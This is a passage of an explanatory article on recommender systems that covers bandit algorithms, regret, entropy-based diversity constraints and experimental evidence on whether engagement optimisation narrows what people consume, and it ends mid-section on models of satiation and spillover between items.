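# Recommender systems that change what people prefer: bandit models, diversity constraints and their cost in reward

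## How does a recommender learn from choices, and what does regret measure?

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person sees from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through, such as videos on a streaming service, posts in a social feed or products in a shop. Most recommenders record what people click, watch or buy, and use that record to pick what to show next. Computer scientists have good mathematical tools for this when a person's tastes are fixed, but tastes may change, and the recommender's own past output can help change them. Agarwal and Brown (2022) modelled this situation in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*. In their model, the user's preferences depend on what the user has already chosen, and the recommender has to learn those preferences while keeping consumption varied. The model extends an older one, the multi-armed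 bandit, and borrows most of its vocabulary.

### One decision, repeated

The bandit model simplifies recommendation to a loop of T rounds. In each round, the recommender shows one of n items, the user responds, and the response determines a number called the reward. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) modeled the news box on Yahoo's front page this way. A click counted as a reward of 1 and no click as 0, so an article's average reward was its click-through rate.

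The reward is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks, watch time or purchases. The social network X ranks its feed by predicted probabilities of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (January 2026), and X describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of those predictions. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a 25-day randomised trial in a university quiz app, with 713 registered participants, in which the reward was instead a correct answer.

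After each round, the recommender receives the user's response to the item it showed, but no information about how the user would have responded to other items. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines (the "arms") sees only what the machine just played pays. Under full feedback, the gambler would see after every round what all n machines would have paid.

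Suppose two articles have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and a recommender with bandit feedback shows each once, then always shows the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better article gets no click on its first showing and the worse one does. The better article's average is then 0 and the other's always stays above 0, so the better article never appears again. Full feedback would correct the mistake within a few rounds, because the recommender would keep collecting data on the hidden article. *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018) finds more generally that the total loss of this follow-the-leader rule stays bounded under full feedback but grows in proportion to T under bandit feedback.

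A recommender has to spend some rounds on items that currently look worse (exploration) and the rest on the item that looks best (exploitation). Many deployed systems do not explore deliberately. *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) notes that several popular neural-network designs for recommendation have no exploration element and may get stuck on a poor policy.

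Bandit algorithms differ mainly in how they explore. The crudest, ε-greedy, shows a random item with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the item with the highest average reward so far. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a live test on push messages, with five options, in which at least 10% of picks were uniformly random. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms instead add a bonus to each item's average and show the item with the highest total. In the standard version the bonus is √(2 log t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of times the item has appeared, and log is the natural logarithm, here and in every formula below. At round 1,000, an item with 10 showings has a bonus of about 1.18 and one with 900 showings has a bonus of about 0.12, so a rarely shown item is shown again even if its early results were poor. Thompson sampling, the oldest of these methods,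 keeps a probability distribution over each item's true average, draws one value from each distribution, and shows the item with the highest draw. It explores because uncertain items sometimes draw high values.

Exploration gives up some reward now to gain more later, so it helps only if enough rounds remain. In the quiz trial, each participant had at most 25 days. Lebedeva and colleagues started each newcomer from estimates based on earlier cohorts, because exploring from scratch could have used up a good part of the available rounds.

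### Where the rewards come from

Theorists make one of two assumptions about rewards. In the stochastic version, each item has a fixed but unknown average reward, and each time the item is shown, its reward is drawn independently around that average. In the adversarial version, an item need not have an average reward. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) illustrate this in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* with a rigged casino whose owner sets each machine's payout anew every round. The adversarial assumption gives guarantees that hold however rewards change, so it is useful even without such an owner, for example if advertisers change what they will pay for some kinds of content.

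Any predictable rule fails if an adversary sets the rewards. With two items, the adversary can give a reward of 0 to the item the rule is about to show and 1 to the other. The rule then earns nothing in T rounds, while at least one of the items must have offered a total of T/2 or more. Choosing items at random prevents the adversary from predicting each choice. The Exp3 algorithm draws each item from a probability distribution and observes the loss (one minus the reward) of only the item shown. To correct for the missing observations, it divides the observed loss by the probability of having shown that item. If an item with probability 0.1 has a loss of 1, Exp3 records an estimated loss of 10 when the item is shown, on average one round in ten, and 0 otherwise, so the estimates average out to the true loss. The probabilities then shrink exponentially with each item's estimated total loss.

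### Regret

How well did the recommender do? Raw reward is a poor guide, because 570 clicks in 1,000 rounds may be excellent for one catalogue and dismal for another. The standard measure is regret: the total reward of the best option in some stated comparison set, minus the reward the algorithm obtained. The comparison set is the benchmark. It has to be limited somehow, since no algorithm could keep up with a sequence of choices that someone picked in hindsight, round by round. As *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* notes, the usual limit is to allow only strategies that make a single decision and repeat it. That gives

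R_T = max_i Σ_t r_t(i) − Σ_t r_t(i_t),

where r_t(i) is the reward item i offers in round t, and i_t is the item that the recommender showed.

Suppose three articles have click rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and an algorithm shows them 800, 150 and 50 times over 1,000 rounds. The expected number of clicks is 480 + 75 + 15 = 570. Showing the best article every time would bring an expected 600. The expected regret is the difference, 30 clicks, or 0.03 per round.

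Regret depends on the benchmark, so an algorithm can have low regret just because the benchmark is weak. An even mix of the three articles would earn about 467 clicks, and against that benchmark the same algorithm has a regret of about −103.

Theorists mostly ask how regret grows with T. Sublinear regret, written o(T), grows more slowly than T itself, and so the average loss per round, R_T/T, goes to zero. If regret is √T, then it is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million; the average loss has meanwhile dropped from 0.01 to 0.001. Linear regret never improves in this sense. An ε-greedy recommender that permanently keeps ε at 0.1 is an example. In the three-article case each random pick loses about 0.133 clicks on average, so the recommender goes on losing about 0.013 per round however long it runs. (Letting ε shrink at a suitable rate fixes this.)

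Good algorithms have regret that grows much more slowly than linearly. With stochastic rewards, UCB's expected regret grows only as log T. With adversarial rewards, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that Exp3's expected regret is at most √(2Tn log n) if the recommender's actions don't affect the rewards. For three items and a million rounds, this bound is about 2,570, or less than 0.003 per round.

### Why one item ends up with nearly all the rounds

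Low regret has a side effect, and it follows from one line of algebra. With stochastic rewards, let δ_i be the gap between the best item's average reward and item i's. Every showing of item i costs δ_i in expectation, so

expected regret = Σ_i δ_i × (expected number of times item i appears).

Each term in the sum is at least zero, so no single term can exceed the total. If the average regret is 0.001 per round, an item with a gap of 0.1 can have been recommended in at most 1% of the rounds. As the average regret goes to zero, the share of every item that is even slightly worse than the best also goes to zero. If one item is uniquely best, its share goes to 1, even though the user's preferences have not changed.

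For some algorithms, we know how often worse items are shown. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, proved that the Gaussian form of the method shows a worse item about 2σ² log T / δ² times, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards. Suppose there are four items, three of them worse than the best by δ = 0.1, and σ = 0.5. By this formula, after T = 10,000 rounds each worse item has been shown about 460 times, and the best item has had 86% of the showings. After a million rounds, each worse item has been shown only about 690 times, and the best item's share is 99.8%. Some exploration has to continue, because a lower bound by Lai and Robbins implies that any algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind must keep showing the worse items a number of times that grows roughly as log T.

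Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, ran 20,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each, with two items that had the same average reward. UCB split the rounds about evenly, while Thompson sampling gave the first item anything from almost none of the rounds to almost all of them, depending on the run. Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025), in *Stable Thompson Sampling*, found much the same in simulations, with every split about equally likely. Regret does not measure this difference, because when the items are equal it is zero whatever the recommender shows. A user could therefore see one item far more often than the other only because of early luck.

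Personalisation changes who sees what, but it does not remove the effect. Li and colleagues used a contextual bandit, which uses features of the user and the article to choose what to show. On Yahoo data covering over 33 million events, it raised clicks by 12.5% over a standard bandit that ignored such features. But for each kind of user, the probabilities still converge on the option with the best expected reward. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, call this convergence the root cause of the skewed feeds they set out to correct.

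The argument holds only when the best item stays the same. With adversarial rewards, an algorithm can have low regret while switching among items as the rewards change. Items also enter and leave real catalogues, and in the quiz app no user could see the same question twice, so in practice "one item" often means one kind of item.

### Measuring how varied the choices are

The item distribution, p = (p_1, …, p_n), gives the share of a person's choices that goes to each item, and so shows how concentrated their consumption is. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such distributions is the simplex, which is a line segment for two items and a triangle for three. Each corner represents choosing the same item every time, and the centre represents an even split. The expected reward of a fixed distribution is the average of the items' rewards, weighted by their shares, so no mixture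 can have a higher expected reward than the best corner, and bandit algorithms move toward that corner.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

d_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the fraction of choices that would have to move to turn one into the other. Between an even split over four items and the distribution (2/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9), it is 5/12, or about 42%.

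Variety within a single distribution calls for another measure, and Agarwal and Brown use entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i.

An item with a share of zero contributes nothing to the entropy. An even split among four items has entropy log 4 ≈ 1.386, the maximum for four items. With shares of (2/3, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9), the first item contributes (2/3) × log(3/2) ≈ 0.270 and the other three together contribute (1/3) × log 9 ≈ 0.732, so the entropy is about 1.003. Choosing the same item every time gives 0. The Thompson sampling example, also with four items, has an entropy of about 0.55 after 10,000 rounds and 0.017 after a million.

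Agarwal and Brown's diversity constraint requires the entropy of the user's choices to be at least some level c. This level can also be written as log n − g, where g is the permitted shortfall from the maximum. With four items, c = 1.003 means g ≈ 0.383. Entropy depends on how often each item is chosen, not on its content, so four nearly identical videos chosen equally often score as high as four videos with nothing in common.

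Regret can also be defined relative to any set S of item distributions, as the reward of the best fixed distribution in S minus the reward obtained. If S is the whole simplex, this is the ordinary comparison with the best single item. If S contains only varied distributions, the comparison is with the best of those, and any reward gap between that distribution and the best single item is counted separately.

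### When today's menu changes tomorrow's preferences

The bandit methods above treat each recommendation as a one-step decision, assuming that showing an item now does not affect later rewards. If choices feed back into preferences, the comparison with a fixed best option becomes less meaningful.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, used a small example to show how badly ordinary regret can miss the effect of an early choice. Suppose that showing item A in the first round makes every later reward 0, whatever the recommender shows, and that showing any other item first makes every later reward 1. A recommender that starts with A earns nothing afterwards, yet its ordinary regret is zero, because the formula holds the history fixed when it substitutes another item, and after A every item earns nothing. Had the recommender shown item B from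 the start, it would have earned 1 in nearly every round. Arora and colleagues call the shortfall against that different history policy regret. They proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear in general, since every algorithm has to show some item first, and that item could be the one that makes every later reward 0.

Recommenders face a further difficulty because they usually show a menu of k items and let the user pick one. Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, observe that with k = 1 their model reduces to the ordinary adversarial bandit. With a longer menu, the recommender generally can't get the user to choose the same item every time. For example, a user who likes all items equally will choose the most profitable one only about once in k rounds, even if it is on every menu. When preferences adapt, each choice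 also changes which distributions of choices the recommender can achieve, in ways that are not known in advance. There may then be no sequence of menus that gets the user to choose the best single item every time, so an algorithm whose reward stays a fixed amount per round below that item's may still be doing as well as possible.

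## Does optimising for engagement narrow what people consume?

An idealised recommender that keeps regret low moves toward showing each user a single item, even if the user's tastes never change. On real platforms people choose from menus, search for things themselves and sometimes leave, so only experiments can show how much consumption narrows in practice. The experiments seem to contradict each other, partly because researchers use "narrowing" for four different things, and partly because they compare recommenders against different baselines.

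### Four claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One user's consumption narrows | Each user's item distribution, in randomly assigned groups with different recommenders |
| Users become more alike | The overlap between different users' choices |
| What the recommender shows narrows | Logs of what appeared on screen, whether or not anyone chose it |
| The user's preferences change | Choices from the same menus, after a period in which the groups had different ones |

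If menus narrow, consumption will usually narrow too because the user has less to choose from, even if their taste hasn't changed. A change in preferences can be seen only when the menus are equal again, and a recommender that has learned from the earlier choices may keep them unequal. Later differences in behaviour could then come from the system's stored data rather than the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, addresses this problem by making the change to recommendations temporary and narrowly targeted. This lets the researchers distinguish later updates to the recommendation policy from short-run persuasion or novelty.

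### How individual and collective diversity can diverge

Variety can rise for every individual while falling for the group, as Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) show with an example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then introduces everyone to A and B, and all four users split their time evenly between those two. Each user's entropy rises from 0 to log 2 ≈ 0.693, while the entropy of their pooled choices falls from log 4 ≈ 1.386 to 0.693.

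Conversely, each user's choices can narrow while the pooled choices stay just as diverse. If four users first spread their choices evenly over four items, and each then settles on a different one, individual entropy falls from 1.386 to 0. Pooled entropy stays at 1.386, so a platform that tracked only each item's total sales would not detect the narrowing.

A standard identity connects these quantities. For m users who make equally many choices,

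H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ_u H(p_u) + (1/m) Σ_u D(p_u ‖ p̄),

where p_u is user u's item distribution, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i) measures how far one distribution is from another. In words, collective diversity equals average individual diversity plus the average difference between a user and the crowd. If individual diversity rises while collective diversity falls, users must have become more alike. In the first example the difference term drops from 1.386 to zero.

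Fleder and Hosanagar's *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) found this combination in simulations and proposed collaborative filtering as the cause. This method, used by the most common recommenders of the time, suggests items that similar people have bought or rated. It can't recommend a product with little sales history, even if a customer would like it. Popular products get recommended, sell more, and then become even easier to recommend.

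### What happened when platforms randomised

Lee and Hosanagar (2017) tested this in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity* on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of visitors saw a panel headed "people who purchased this item also purchased", another tenth or so saw a version based on what people viewed, and the rest saw no recommendations. Both panels made total purchases more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the leading product subcategory had 5.6% of purchases, against 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five had 14.5%, against 10.0%. Less popular products also sold more in absolute terms, but popular ones gained more.

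Lee and Hosanagar found no clear change in individual diversity across the site as a whole. Among film buyers, individual diversity rose while aggregate diversity fell, as in the simulations. But only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of them bought one item. A single purchase can't show whether someone's consumption is varied, so the experiment was much better suited to measuring the concentration of sales than the variety in one person's purchases.

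Spotify's experiment had the opposite result. Between 18 April and 2 May 2019, the company showed a shelf of ten podcasts to 852,937 paying users in seventeen countries who had never streamed a podcast there. For about half of them, a neural network picked the ten from the user's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country. Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, it also narrowed individual listening, lowering the entropy of each person's streams over thirteen categories by 11.51%. Users became less alike, with differences between them increasing by 5.96% on a measure based on the angle between each person's category shares and the average. Streams also spread more evenly across podcasts. The Gini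 coefficient, which is 0 if all podcasts are equally popular and close to 1 if a few get nearly all the streams, was 0.642 with personalisation and 0.692 without it.

The 11.51% figure needs some care because personalisation brought in 36.33% more podcast listeners, who may differ from the people who would have listened anyway, so a direct comparison of listeners mixes two populations. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have streamed a podcast in either group, and still found that entropy fell by 0.070. But listeners increased by more than streams did, so the average listener streamed about 5% less and had fewer chances to cover several categories. Entropy also depends on how many category tags a podcast has, because Spotify's data split each stream evenly among the podcast's tags. One stream of a show with four tags has entropy 1.386, while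 one stream of a show with a single tag has entropy 0. Some of the apparent narrowing could therefore come from people choosing shows with fewer tags, which Holtz and colleagues could not separate out.

The comparison groups probably explain much of why recommendations made users more alike in one experiment and less alike in the other. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations, so a panel built from other people's purchases pulled shoppers toward common products. Spotify's control group already had a list of popular podcasts, and personalisation moved people away from it. The experiments also measured different things, products sold at the retailer and categories of content at Spotify.

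Neither experiment varied the objective. Spotify designed both of its lists solely to increase podcast consumption. A strict test of whether optimising *for engagement* narrows consumption would compare it with optimising for something else, using equally good algorithms. The short-video case study in *WatchLens* (2026) directly compared lists of videos from one category with lists from five, but the outcomes it reports are about how people moved through sessions.

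### Newer recommenders

Lee and Hosanagar's data are from 2013, and the retailer used a simple form of collaborative filtering. The largest recent experiment suggests that concentration can fall as recommenders improve. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, studied 8,559,252 of its subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the initial recommender, while the other received every algorithm update Netflix released during that time.

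The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares, which is 0.25 for four equally popular titles and 1 if everyone watches the same one. The updates reduced this index by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles, and total viewing hours went up by 0.37%. Most of the shift was from the most popular 5% of titles to the rest of the more popular half of the catalogue, and the less popular half hardly gained.

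Aridor and colleagues explain this with the popularity bias that Fleder and Hosanagar described. When a recommender has only weak evidence about someone's tastes, it recommends hits. Better algorithms learn more from the same data and can match people with moderately popular titles sooner, but the least popular titles still generate too little data for this. On this account, the concentration in the retail experiment arose partly because the recommender inferred tastes crudely. Netflix optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for long-term retention. None of the updates was designed to spread viewing across more titles, so engagement and collective variety rose together without a diversity rule.

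The experiment tested updates to an already personalised system over two months, and the effects were small. It is also weaker evidence about individuals than about the audience as a whole, because it did not measure the variety of content each person watched. A subscriber who plays more distinct titles may still be watching only crime dramas.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) makes a broader comparison, using a statistical model of Netflix users' choices instead of a direct experiment. Replacing the current recommender with a list of popular titles would reduce engagement by an estimated 12%, and replacing it with matrix factorisation, an older personalised method, would reduce it by 4%. Both changes would also greatly reduce the diversity of consumption. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and hardly improve diversity. These estimates depend on the model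 correctly predicting how people would respond to recommenders they did not have.

### Simulating a longer loop

Spotify's lists stayed the same for the whole experiment and disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast. The retailer retrained its system every three days, but only for two weeks. Researchers mostly use simulations to study what happens when a recommender retrains for years on choices it has influenced.

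*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. On each simulated day, each customer buys as many items as they did on that day in the real data. For each item, the customer follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and picks from a list of 20, with higher-scored items more likely to be chosen. Otherwise the customer chooses independently from a set made up of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often bought before and 20% random items that are new to them. At the end of each month the recommender retrains on the new purchases, including those it caused, so an item that sells because it was recommended scores higher and appears on more lists.

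After 24 simulated months, individual users' purchases were more evenly spread with full adoption of recommendations than with none. The average individual Gini coefficient was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the algorithm. But most algorithms made total demand more concentrated, by up to 28%. Their effect on the overlap between users' purchases varied widely. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items and increased the average overlap by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm compared, reduced the overlap by 33% and left total demand about as concentrated as it would have been without recommendations.

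*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added listening data from the music service Last.fm and tested eight algorithms. At the end of the simulations, individuals again tended to consume more evenly when adoption was higher, slightly so for groceries on Amazon and strongly so for music on Last.fm. Collective concentration rose with adoption on Amazon, in one case from a Gini coefficient of 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, but the same recommenders changed it little on Last.fm.

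The follow-up tracked each simulation month by month, and individual diversity fell steadily at every adoption rate. Its abstract calls the increases in individual diversity found in static comparisons "illusory", which seems too strong. Diversity fell even at an adoption rate of zero, where no simulated user ever takes a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused that decline. The rules for independent choice can explain it, because they draw heavily on past purchases and make popular items more attractive. The effect of recommendations within the simulation can be isolated only by comparing different adoption rates at the same moment, and that comparison mostly shows more even individual consumption at higher rates.

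Barlacchi and colleagues measure diversity with an individual Gini coefficient calculated only over items the user has already consumed, so it captures evenness and ignores breadth. A user who plays two artists ten times each scores the same as one who plays two hundred artists ten times each. The coefficient also tends to rise as a history gets longer. Take a user with fixed tastes who buys one item 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. After two purchases the coefficient is 0 whatever they bought, and after a hundred it is about 0.3. The simulations begin with months of real data, which weakens this effect, but some of the downward trend in diversity may still come from longer histories.

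People can spread their consumption more evenly without exploring anything new. On Last.fm, one algorithm made individual users' listening more even, mainly by shifting plays among music they already knew.

Other results depend on how the simulated users behave. These users follow recommendations equally often regardless of their quality, and they have no price sensitivity, brand loyalty or appetite for novelty. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work by Zeng and colleagues in which a different model of user behaviour produced significantly different predictions about diversity. The reinforcing mechanism is plausible, and the retail experiment fits it, but we can't tell from the simulations how strong it is on a real platform.

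### Narrowing that users choose

People might also narrow their own consumption, with the recommender only reflecting their choices. The best evidence on this concerns political videos, where the worry is more about one-sidedness and extremity than about low entropy.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a site resembling YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose each next one from a menu of four, up to five videos in all. The balanced recommender offered two videos from the same political side as the one just watched and two from the other side, while the slanted recommender offered three from the same side and one from the other.

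Slanted menus led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than balanced menus did, and led conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. If everyone clicked at random, the first choice would match the side of the starting video 75% of the time. Because the slant follows the latest video, the favoured side can switch, and the figures for the next three choices would be 62.5%, 56.3% and 53.1%. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% for balanced menus, so a gap of 12 points can arise without any change in preferences.

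In every group of liberals and conservatives, whichever menus they had, participants also chose videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 points more often than random clicking would produce. In the experiment, this selection by users was smaller than the shift that slanted menus alone would produce.

Political attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The only two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted menus made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who began with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. The starting video also affected moderates' attitudes, by two or three times the detectable amount in some estimates, so the surveys could detect persuasion. In the fourth experiment, participants had no choice of videos and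 watched sequences that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. This stronger treatment had no substantial effect on attitudes either.

Observational studies attribute more of what people watch to their own choices. Liu and colleagues describe research in which people often reached political videos on YouTube through links on other websites, and viewers of extreme channels tended to be subscribers already. In another study they cite, automated accounts with an extremist viewing history switched to moderate videos, and YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the earlier history. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2024) reported on a further study, whose co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do.

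These findings are evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm pushes large numbers of people toward extremism. They are weaker evidence about narrowing in general. A person may have subscribed to a channel because the platform once recommended it. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, and later studies can't show what the previous version did. An observational study of Spotify that Holtz and colleagues discuss points the other way. The music people picked for themselves was more varied than what algorithms picked for them, and people who came to listen to more varied music did so by moving away from algorithmic recommendations.

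### Do the effects last?

Spotify's data contain the most direct evidence about persistence. During the experiment, personalisation affected podcast streams even from parts of the app where the recommendations did not appear. Streams from those parts rose by 10.47%, and their entropy fell by 3.31% among people who streamed there, compared with a 17.70% fall on the home screen. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore influence what people look for on their own. A simpler possibility is that people find a show on the home screen and later return to it through search or their library, which would be a lasting effect but would not necessarily mean that their tastes had changed.

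After the experiment, the effects on streams, individual entropy and differences between users shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues followed the users until 17 July, eleven weeks after the experiment ended. For the first few weeks, Spotify had removed the shelf for everyone, so both groups had the same menu and the comparison is a fairly good test of whether the effects lasted. From late May, however, Spotify gave the personalised shelf to all users, including the former control group, so the later weeks don't compare users who had personalised podcast recommendations with users who never did. The groups' original treatment also differed only slightly, by a single list of ten podcasts for two weeks at most.

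The YouTube-style experiments tested attitudes immediately after an average of 23 minutes of viewing. Liu and colleagues point out that this is much longer than the median of 101 seconds in the persuasion experiments they reviewed. It is still very short compared with years of daily use, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. Some feelings may also be easier to shift than policy views. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain on an experiment with X's feed during the 2024 US election noted that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect, at least in the short term.

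The experiments show that people choose differently while they are shown different recommendations, but not that recommenders cause lasting changes in preferences. The Spotify follow-up is modest evidence against lasting change after brief, mild exposure. None of the experiments could detect changes that build up slowly over months. The Netflix experiment was the longest, at 60 days, but its reported results stop there, with no later period in which both groups received the same recommendations.

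## In what ways can past choices change later ones?

Experiments so far have been too short to detect slow changes in preferences, so theorists assume a rule for how today's choice changes tomorrow's preferences and work out what a recommender would do to someone whose preferences followed that rule. Under some rules people come to want more of what they have had, and under others they want less. Agarwal and Brown's model, covered in the next section, allows either direction because each item's score can depend on the whole mix of past choices. The models in this section are more specific, and in nearly all of them the recommender shows one item at a time instead of a menu.

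### Success that attracts more of the same

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, modelled a platform whose audience depends on its record. Each user visits once, and the platform doesn't know what they like. The probability that the next visitor likes item i is

(S_i + θ_i)^α / Σ_j (S_j + θ_j)^α,

where S_i is the number of rewards item i has earned so far, θ_i is its initial popularity, and α is the strength of the reinforcement. If the visitor likes the item on show, it earns a reward of 1 with probability μ_i. Otherwise it earns nothing. Nobody's taste changes in this model, but the audience does, much as a news site with liberal articles attracts liberal readers.

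Suppose two items have μ = 0.5 and μ = 0.3, each starts with a popularity of 1, and α = 1. Half of visitors like each item at first, so the better one earns a reward 25% of the time and the worse one 15%. If the worse item succeeds first, two thirds of visitors then like it, its success rate rises to 20%, and the better item's falls to 16.7%. After a second success, the rates are 22.5% for the worse item and 12.5% for the better one. A recommender that picks the item with the higher current success rate will then choose the wrong one, and each success from that choice will widen the gap.

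Shah and colleagues measured regret against a policy that always shows the best item. The last column of the table applies to the standard UCB algorithm.

| Reinforcement α | Lowest achievable growth of regret | Value at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants | Growth under UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log T | 14 | log T |
| 0.5 | √(T log T) | 3,700 | T |
| 1 | log² T | 190 | T |
| 3 | log³ T | 2,600 | T |

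Weak reinforcement can lead to a larger loss of reward than moderate reinforcement, because the audience recovers more slowly from the recommender's experiments. Any good algorithm needs roughly log T successes on the worse item to be confident that it is worse. With α = 1, those successes mean that a fraction of about (log T)/t of visitors at round t still don't like the best item. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so the total loss is about log² T. With α = 0.5, the fraction is the square root of (log T)/t, which shrinks much more slowly.

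UCB fails because it counts a visitor's indifference as evidence against the item. Suppose that in the example the better item has earned nothing by round 10,000, while the other has earned about 3,000 rewards. Only about one visitor in 3,000 now likes the better item. With the usual bonus, UCB would show it about 140 more times in the next 990,000 rounds, while its audience keeps shrinking. The chance that it ever earns a reward is below 1%. Shah and colleagues proved that under UCB the best item always has a positive probability of never earning a reward, which makes expected regret linear.

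When α is above 1, exploring at random for a while still leads to linear regret. Shah and colleagues' solution, Balanced Exploration, shows the item with the fewest rewards so far until every item reaches a target number of rewards, which keeps the audience evenly split. It then commits to the item that needed the fewest showings to reach the target. In the example, 100 rewards would take about 400 showings of the better item and 670 of the worse one. The method's regret is close to the lowest achievable.

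In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), users choose from all the items, and an item's probability of being chosen grows with its past rewards. The platform can only offer a payment, such as a coupon, for choosing a particular item. If reinforcement is stronger than linear (α > 1), one item eventually gets every choice. The platform therefore pays users to explore, then pays them to choose the apparent best item until it leads, and then stops paying. Both its regret and its total payments grow only as log T. But if reinforcement grows faster than any power of past rewards, no policy can keep both sublinear, presumably because an early lead becomes too expensive to reverse.

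### Fatigue and spillovers between items

Repetition can also make people want something less. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) note that shoppers switch brands even after researchers account for price, design and promotion, and that psychologists often explain this by satiation. Familiarity can also increase liking, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. People may like a song more after its first few plays and less after the next fifty, and a model in which repetition can only raise or only lower liking would then fit only part of that history. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for three psychological effects relevant to recommenders and gave each a mathematical form.

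In the rebounding model, each item has a satiation level s, which starts at zero. After each round it becomes

s ← ρ(s + 1) if the recommender showed the item, and s ← ρs if not,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of satiation that remains. The reward is the item's base reward minus a multiple of s. With a base of 3, a multiple of 1 and ρ = 0.5, three showings in a row earn 3, 2.5 and 2.25. A fourth would earn 2.13, but after one round of rest the item earns 2.56.

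When users tire of repeated items, a recommender that always shows the currently best item can earn less in total. Suppose item B has a base reward of 2.75, item A has a base reward of 2, and three rounds remain. Showing B every time earns 2.75 + 2.25 + 2 = 7. Showing B, A, B earns 2.75 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.25, because B's reward partly recovers while A is shown. Leqi and colleagues proved that if all items have the same base reward and satiate equally, the best policy is to cycle through them. Maximising reward then produces variety without a diversity rule, the opposite of what happens in the fixed-taste bandit.

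When items differ, the best schedule is slow to compute. Leqi and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find it for five items and 30 rounds. Planning at most 15 rounds at a time took under two seconds and earned almost as much. To learn the satiation rates, their algorithm first spends about T^(2/3) rounds showing each item many times in a row. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) log T against a lenient benchmark, the best plan for each short block of rounds given the satiation the recommender has already caused. Real users might leave during the exploration phase because it repeats each item until they tire of it.

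Someone who is sick of one pizzeria probably won't want the one next door either, yet satiation in the rebounding model stays with a single item. Sato and Ito (2025), in *Influential Bandits*, let each showing affect every item. They work with losses instead of rewards, so lower is better. After the recommender shows item i, the loss of each item j changes by a fixed amount:

loss_j ← loss_j + A_ij.

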